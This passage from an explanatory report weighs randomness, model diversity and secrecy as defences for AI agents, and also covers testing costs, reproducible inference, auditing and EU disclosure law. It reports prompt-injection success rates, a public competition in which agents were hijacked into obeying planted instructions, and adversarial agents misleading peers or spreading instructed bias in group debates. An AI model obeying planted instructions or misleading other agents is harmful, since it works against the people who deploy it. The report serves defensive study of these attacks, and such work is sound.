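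Other tests let attackers change their attack between attempts, so their results reflect persistence as well as chance. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on a model from November 2025 had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The lower measured rates suggest that some attacks or tasks are much harder than others, so p^N can greatly overstate how much repeated attempts help an attacker.

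Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With extra safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

Newer models resist known attacks far better. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks selected because they had worked across several models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against this model after one attempt and a 1.0% chance after 15. The best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

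An attacking program trained on the test scenarios did much better. It made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against Fable 5.1, succeeding in 57% of attempts and at least once in 38 scenarios. Adding a filter that inspects what the agent reads cut the success rate to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. Real attackers would rarely know the exact task, and repeated attempts would make them easier to detect.

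CAISI also analysed a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

An attacker can try many agents at once, for instance by emailing the same malicious instruction to 1,000 of them. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of obeying, ten will obey on average, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%. If the agents were identical and deterministic and saw the email in the same context, either all of them would obey or none would. Random choice is therefore dangerous if a single victim can give the attacker access to a shared system, but it may be a useful defence if the attacker needs hundreds of victims at once.

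### Mixed groups of models

An operator can have a committee of several models vote before acting. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, committees of five to seven different models were the most effective defence, cutting an attack's success rate by 47 to 55 percentage points from the 73.8% it achieved on the most vulnerable single model. Comparing a committee with the weakest model exaggerates the benefit, since an operator could instead switch to a stronger model. Committees of models from a single family seemed to gain less, though the study did not measure by how much. Each extra model also adds to the cost.

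Voting among models helps only if most of them usually resist the attack. If an attack fools each of five independent models 30% of the time, it fools a majority 16% of the time. If it fools each of them 60% of the time, it fools a majority 68% of the time, which is worse than using a single model.

A committee of models does not necessarily make the population diverse. If 10,000 users run the same committee of five models, an attack that beats one user's committee will probably beat most of the others. To limit how far one signal spreads, different users' agents have to respond to it differently.

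Models can also correct one another by debating, although an attacker can use the same exchange to mislead them. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over five rounds. One of the three was an attacker that argued confidently for a wrong answer. They then replaced one of the two honest agents with an honest agent running gpt-oss-120b, a model from another family. The table shows how often at least one honest agent ended up with a wrong answer to a question that all the honest agents had first answered correctly.

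| Model and subject | No attacker | One attacker | One attacker and an honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The outsider helped in all three cases, but diversity may not be the whole reason. The last column includes the outsider's own answers, and the outsider may have been harder to mislead than the agent it replaced. In the two GPT-4.1 tests, both models came from OpenAI, so these rows don't show whether mixing models from different companies helps.

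An outsider can also be hostile. In groups of Llama agents with no other attacker, replacing one agent with an honest outsider raised final accuracy from 42% to 71%, while a hostile outsider lowered it to 22%. By these figures, the replacement raises expected accuracy if the chance that the outsider is hostile is below 29/(29 + 20), or about 59%. Nilayam and colleagues apply a similar formula to the share of first-round changes that led to wrong answers. Their break-even point of 98% is too high because this measure underestimates the damage a hostile agent does over five rounds.

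The results that cast the most doubt on diversity as a defence come from *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which studied groups of agents that wrote and reviewed code, assessed job applicants or reviewed scientific papers over five rounds. In most settings, the variance between the agents' scores fell by about half or more as they read one another's views.

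The coding groups produced up to 50% fewer security flaws overall. But some types of flaw became more common in code that the reviewers considered ready for use, and several of these were the same across models. One lets an outsider redirect a site's visitors to another address. An attacker who knows that models tend to make and overlook this mistake could look for it in many unrelated programs.

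In the hiring groups, the researchers instructed one agent to favour applicants according to ethnic or gender stereotypes for two rounds. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it for the few rounds that remained after the instruction ended. The runs were too short to show whether the bias would fade later, as it did on average in the groups that checked security alerts.

Repeating each run with different random seeds varied the wording and scores but did not remove these problems, and neither did mixing models from different families. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that neither approach works, but mixing models may still have partly reduced the problems. They used only open models from Qwen, DeepSeek, Nvidia and Kimi, so combinations that include the leading closed models might do better or worse.

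Mixed groups can lose correct answers as well as find them. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026), teams that combined models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic found diagnoses that single-company teams had missed. On one dataset, however, they did no better overall than a team of OpenAI models, because the other two models outvoted a correct OpenAI model in enough cases to offset the gains.

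### Are models from different makers diverse enough?

*ThinkTrap* (2025) used automated search to find prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers and tie up the computers it runs on. Prompts built for one model usually worked much less well on others, even within the same family, though models fine-tuned on the same data seemed more likely to share the weakness. A population of agents built on different models would give good protection against such prompts, at least until an attacker designed them against several models at once.

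Diversity protects less against errors that models share. The similarity measurements described at the start showed strongly correlated mistakes even among leading models from competing companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families may therefore overstate how diverse a system is.

Studies of software show that diversity still brings a partial benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote three versions of the same program and the system used the majority's output. Average failures fell from about 387 to 131. In another study it describes, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The gain depended much more on the choice of models than on the programming language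 or the prompts.

Adding a person may increase diversity more than adding another model. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) tested pairs of programs in which the pair fails only when both programs fail. In almost all its tests, pairing a human-written program with a model-written one improved reliability more than pairing two human-written programs or two model-written ones. On one task, the mixed pair's gain was about twice that of a pair written by models.

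A varied mixture of agents can also include a weak one. In the harder coding test of Claude Fable 5.1, safety filters sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filters chose which requests to redirect, so the results don't cleanly compare the two models. But they do show that an attacker may need to beat only the weakest model in a system, even when most users think they are dealing with the strongest.

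Company names are therefore a poor guide to which models to combine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring how often models fail together and repeating the measurement whenever one of them changes. To limit herding, an operator would also need to test whether the same planted signal moves the models in the same direction, since models that make different mistakes on an exam can still all sell in response to the same headline.

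## What concealment and randomness cost in testing and disclosure

Randomness, diversity and secrecy make agents harder to predict for attackers, but also for testers looking for faults, regulators checking compliance and honest people who have to deal with the agents.

### How many runs a test needs

A deterministic agent needs only one test run per input, but a random agent may pass once and fail the next time. If it fails with probability p on each independent run, the probability of n runs in a row without a failure is

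(1 − p)^n

A tester needs 2,995 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent fails on a given input less than once in 1,000 runs. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The number of runs needed is close to 3 divided by the failure-rate limit, so a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in total to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

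Testing 1,000 inputs at one cent per run would cost $10 for the deterministic agent and about $30,000 for the random one. Stopping after 20 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Even a rate of one in 1,000 may be too high for a large population, because a few agents would still fail.

To estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use, a tester can draw about 3,000 typical inputs at random and run each one once, whether or not the agent behaves randomly. Randomness makes extra runs necessary when the tester wants assurance about one particular input, which matters because attackers choose their inputs. Even with a deterministic agent, a single run covers only that exact input, and changing a word or a date may change the result. Lucas and colleagues advised avoiding randomness in classifiers where possible, partly because it makes testing difficult.

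Diversity also adds work. If 10,000 agents run the same model with the same instructions, a tester who finds a fault in one has found it in all of them, and the developer can fix them all with one update. If the agents run on five models, testers have to run every test on all five, and up to five developers have to make repairs. Five models can also form ten different committees of three, and each committee may behave differently.

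An update to a shared model can repair every agent at once, but it can also spread a new fault to all of them, much as the update to Gemini 2.5 Flash suddenly changed which products shopping agents bought. Operators can reduce this risk by updating a small share of the agents first. They also need to test agents in groups, since the agents that checked security alerts made different decisions together than alone.

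### Why models vary at temperature zero

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its temperature is set to zero. That setting should make the model deterministic, because it then always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word).

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the chip divides up its sums. A token's score can therefore change very slightly depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this change may alter which one the model picks, and the rest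 of the answer can then diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published this explanation in September 2025. The company found that changes in server load were the main reason for the unpredictability. Many people had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, as Willison (2025) notes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. According to an OpenAI forum summary of the company's post, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the same prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs. Suiche reports in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* that the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens.

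Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical, but a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

Later work has tried to lower this overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced it to about 34%. But the overhead can be much higher when only some users need reproducible answers. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), making just one of 11 requests reproducible cut the server's total output by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower calculations. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly use reproducible inference for debugging and verification. Its method generates text at normal speed, then checks the requests that must be reproducible and redoes any part that fails.

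In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a faster way to make every request reproducible. Most of the fast calculations give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in batches padded to a fixed size. In one comparison, generating one token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary calculations, 88.4 with the kind Thinking Machines introduced and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun guarantees reproducible results only on the same hardware and software, with the same number format and the same division of work between chips.

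A tester who uses a commercial model over the internet usually controls none of these conditions. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that had used commercial models. Only five were complete enough to run, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of any. Such failures can come from missing code or data as well as from variation in the models.

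This variation does little to stop attackers either, because it leaves the model's main tendencies in place.

### Replaying a random decision

An operator can make an agent unpredictable to outsiders but reproducible for an auditor. Computers usually generate random numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence. If the operator uses a secure generator, records the seed and keeps it secret, an attacker cannot predict the agent's random choices. The operator can later give the seed to an auditor, who can use it to replay them.

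Hydari and Iqbal (2026) write in *The Token Not Taken* that an auditor can reproduce a model's output if they have the same model, input, method of choosing tokens, random number generator state and numerical conditions. Zhao and colleagues add that the server has to tie the random numbers to each request, not to the request's place in the batch.

Replaying a whole agent takes more than replaying one answer. A customer-support agent handling a refund dispute, one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, may look up the refund policy, the customer's account and the order's status before it decides. A seed cannot bring back an old web page or undo a change to a database, so the operator also has to save what the agent read and what each tool returned.

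Even a complete replay explains only one decision. It does not show how often the agent would make the same mistake, so the tester still needs thousands of runs with different seeds. It also does not prove that a repair has worked, because once the developer changes the model, the same seed may produce a different answer by chance even if the fault remains.

A dishonest operator could also choose a seed that gives the outcome it wants. Suppose an agent randomly approves half of all loan applications with a certain profile, and the operator wants to reject one applicant. The operator could try different seeds until one produced a rejection, which would take two attempts on average, and then show the auditor a valid replay. To prevent this, the operator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed before applications arrive. The fingerprint does not reveal the seed, but the auditor can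 use it to check that the operator did not change the seed later.

A secret seed also does not stop an attacker from predicting roughly how many agents in a large population will respond to a planted signal.

### What EU law requires

EU law requires firms to test trading algorithms and requires some disclosure from platforms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to have a method for testing a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The method must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it continues to work in stressed markets. The firm must run these tests separately from its live systems and set limits on the algorithm's orders and positions in advance. It must also record every material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it.

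Each year the firm must review its algorithms and run stress tests with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These tests show whether the system can handle the load, but not whether a false headline would make it sell.

The articles on testing don't require algorithms to be deterministic or specify how many test runs are enough, so a firm whose algorithm makes random choices has to decide how many to do. The duties also apply to each firm separately. The ban on contributing to disorderly trading could in principle cover herding, but these articles don't require firms to test their algorithms together with those of other firms. Many algorithms could therefore pass their own tests and still all sell at once.

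These rules are in force and apply to AI, although they do not mention it. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing for national supervisors that covers testing and touches on AI (ESMA, 2026). According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual reviews, but the briefing is not binding.

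Article 5 of Regulation 2019/1150, often called the Platform-to-Business Regulation, requires online marketplaces and search engines to describe the main parameters that determine their rankings and the relative importance of those parameters. They do not have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, allow someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. A search engine might therefore have to say that links from other sites matter, but not how many suspicious links would trigger a penalty.

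The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists this regulation among the laws that the proposed Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital rules, would repeal. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* describes negotiations in Parliament and the Council that were still under way in spring 2026, so Article 5 remained in force then. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, notes that lawmakers would also have to amend the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, because it relies on the older regulation to define services such as search engines.

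The reason given for the repeal is that newer laws have superseded the regulation, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*. One of these laws is the Digital Services Act. Its Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. Article 27 has no exemption for information that would help manipulators, but Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10* notes that platforms don't have to list every parameter.

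The two articles overlap only partly. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that Article 5 is meant to protect businesses that sell through a platform, while Article 27 mainly protects consumers. According to Freshfields, Article 27 also does not apply to search engines. If lawmakers repeal Article 5 without replacing it, a small search engine might have no comparable duty to explain its rankings to the public.

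Neither article clearly covers an agent that shops on a buyer's behalf. A marketplace may have to explain why it lists a product first, but the rules don't clearly require the agent's developer to explain why the agent tends to choose products in the top row.

### How secrecy can backfire

Hiding a rule can make an operator's own decisions less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied a bank that decides who gets a loan. Applicants can change the data that the bank sees, for instance by holding several credit cards, without becoming any more likely to repay. The researchers compared a bank that publishes its rule with one that keeps the same rule secret, and defined

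price of opacity = error rate with a secret rule − error rate with a public rule

If the result is positive, secrecy makes the bank less accurate.

Suppose that people with a credit score of at least 600 repay their loans and that any applicant can raise their score by up to 50 points through gaming. A bank that publishes its rule can require a score of 650. Everyone who starts at 600 or more can reach 650, and nobody below 600 can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

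Now the bank hides the requirement, and applicants conclude from their friends' experiences that it is 640. Creditworthy applicants who start between 600 and 639 raise their scores to 640, and those between 640 and 649 do nothing, so the bank rejects them all. If a fifth of all applicants are in the 600–649 range, the price of opacity is 20 percentage points. A guess of 649 would have done just as much damage, because everyone who used it would still fall short. Guessing too high does less harm. If applicants think the requirement is 660, only those between 600 and 609 give up and miss out on a loan they should have received.

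Ghalme and colleagues also simulated this process with about 20,000 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few of its decisions, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. With few examples, the bank turned down roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a public rule. People with few social connections are likely to suffer most, because they see fewer decisions.

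These losses arise partly because the bank sets its requirement as if applicants will know the rule, then keeps the rule secret. A bank that could predict applicants' guesses could set a better requirement, but secrecy makes their behaviour harder to predict. However, Ghalme and colleagues also give a simulated example in which secrecy improved accuracy. The loan data are limited because the researchers judged creditworthiness by Prosper's own risk grades, not by whether applicants repaid their loans.

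Later theory points to partial disclosure. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) modelled people who cannot see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. They also found that secrecy can backfire. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that the most accurate policy is sometimes to truthfully reveal only part of the rule, as when a lender says it does not consider collateral. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies an operator that must by law disclose something, can choose what to disclose, and designs its rule and disclosure together.

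All these models concern people with a legitimate reason to respond to the rule. They are therefore most relevant to search rankings and shopping, where honest site owners and sellers need to know what a system rewards. They are less relevant to spoofing, because an honest trader does not need to know how other firms' algorithms read the order book.

### How public randomness can help

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that a random rule can discourage gaming even if everyone knows the probabilities. Their simplest example applies to a marketplace that wants to list only reliable sellers. Half the sellers are reliable and have a certificate. The others can fake one for $50, and a listing is worth $100 to any seller.

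If the marketplace lists only sellers with a certificate, every unreliable seller fakes one. The marketplace then lists everyone and is right about only half of them. Suppose it instead lists every seller with a certificate and a random half of those without. A fake certificate now raises a seller's chance of a listing from 50% to 100%, which is worth $50, no more than the fake costs. Unreliable sellers therefore have no reason to buy one. The marketplace lists all the reliable sellers and rejects half of the unreliable ones, so it is right 75% of the time.

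But once sellers stop buying fake certificates, the marketplace has a reason to break its promise. It could reject everyone without a certificate and be right every time. If sellers expect this, they will go back to buying fakes. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their model, a random rule that beats every fixed rule always has this weakness, so it works only if the operator is bound to it. Publishing a fingerprint of the random seed in advance could help, because an auditor could then check that the marketplace had used the promised probabilities.

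Noisy information can have the same effect without a promise. Suppose the marketplace can't see the certificates, only the result of a rough check that every seller with a certificate passes and half of the others pass by chance. If it lists every seller who passes, a fake certificate is again worth only $50, and the marketplace is again right 75% of the time. It doesn't need to make a promise because it can't tell which of the sellers who pass have certificates. Braverman and Garg suggest that limiting what an institution can see may be easier than making it stick to a random rule.

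The example favours randomness because the marketplace cannot raise its standard. A fixed rule would work better if the marketplace could require a certificate that cost $100 or more to fake but that reliable sellers could still get cheaply. The law may require identical applicants to receive identical decisions. The mathematical results also cover only decisions based on a single feature, whereas most agents consider many.

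The two theories are compatible. Ghalme and colleagues show the danger of keeping people from learning a rule. In Braverman and Garg's theory, people know the rule, including its probabilities, but not the outcome of each draw.

### How much to disclose

People who favour disclosure argue that outsiders can find faults that an operator has missed or would prefer to ignore. A seller who lost a high ranking or an applicant who was refused a loan can't challenge the decision without knowing what it was based on. Disclosure also lets honest people adapt, as in the loan example. Secrets also tend to leak. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign in which people donated their data to help reconstruct SCHUFA's secret credit-scoring formula.

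The argument for secrecy is that manipulators can learn exactly what to do from a published rule, as link spammers did from PageRank. If the rule is hidden, they have to experiment, which takes time and may expose them. A precise threshold for detecting fraud or spoofing is especially useful to attackers, who can stay just below it, and most honest users don't need to know it.

The protection secrecy gives therefore depends largely on how easily an attacker can experiment. Anyone can put thousands of questions to a public language model, so hiding which package names it tends to invent mainly keeps defenders from blocking those names. An attacker who has to risk arrest or spend a lot of money on each attempt learns much more slowly, so publishing the details could save them a great deal of work.

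One compromise is to publish what a system is meant to do and keep the exact weights and thresholds private. A marketplace could state that it ranks products by price, delivery time and customer ratings, and that payments from sellers do not count. Outsiders could then test whether payment raises a product's ranking, without learning how to manipulate the other factors. A vague aim such as "showing the best products" would give them nothing to test.

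Another option is to show the details only to people with a duty to keep them confidential. Freshfields explains that the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo annual independent audits and to give data to regulators and vetted researchers. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) calls such disclosure to oversight bodies "vertical transparency" and argues it is essential for understanding the combined risks of systems such as social media recommenders.

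Confidential audits require the public to trust the auditor, and each additional person who sees the details could leak them. Details can also become public by accident, as Churilov's list of invented package names did. An annual audit can go out of date, so auditors would need to repeat the main tests after each important model update. EU trading firms already have to do this for their algorithms.

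Operators can also wait to publish details until attackers can no longer use them. An exchange could then randomly vary how many price levels it hides, which the researchers who simulated the markets avoided because traders could not easily verify the changes. The exchange would publish a hash of the random seed that determines the changes before trading begins, then release the seed after the market closes. Traders could then check every change made that day, and a spoofer would learn nothing about the next day's changes as long as the exchange used a new seed.
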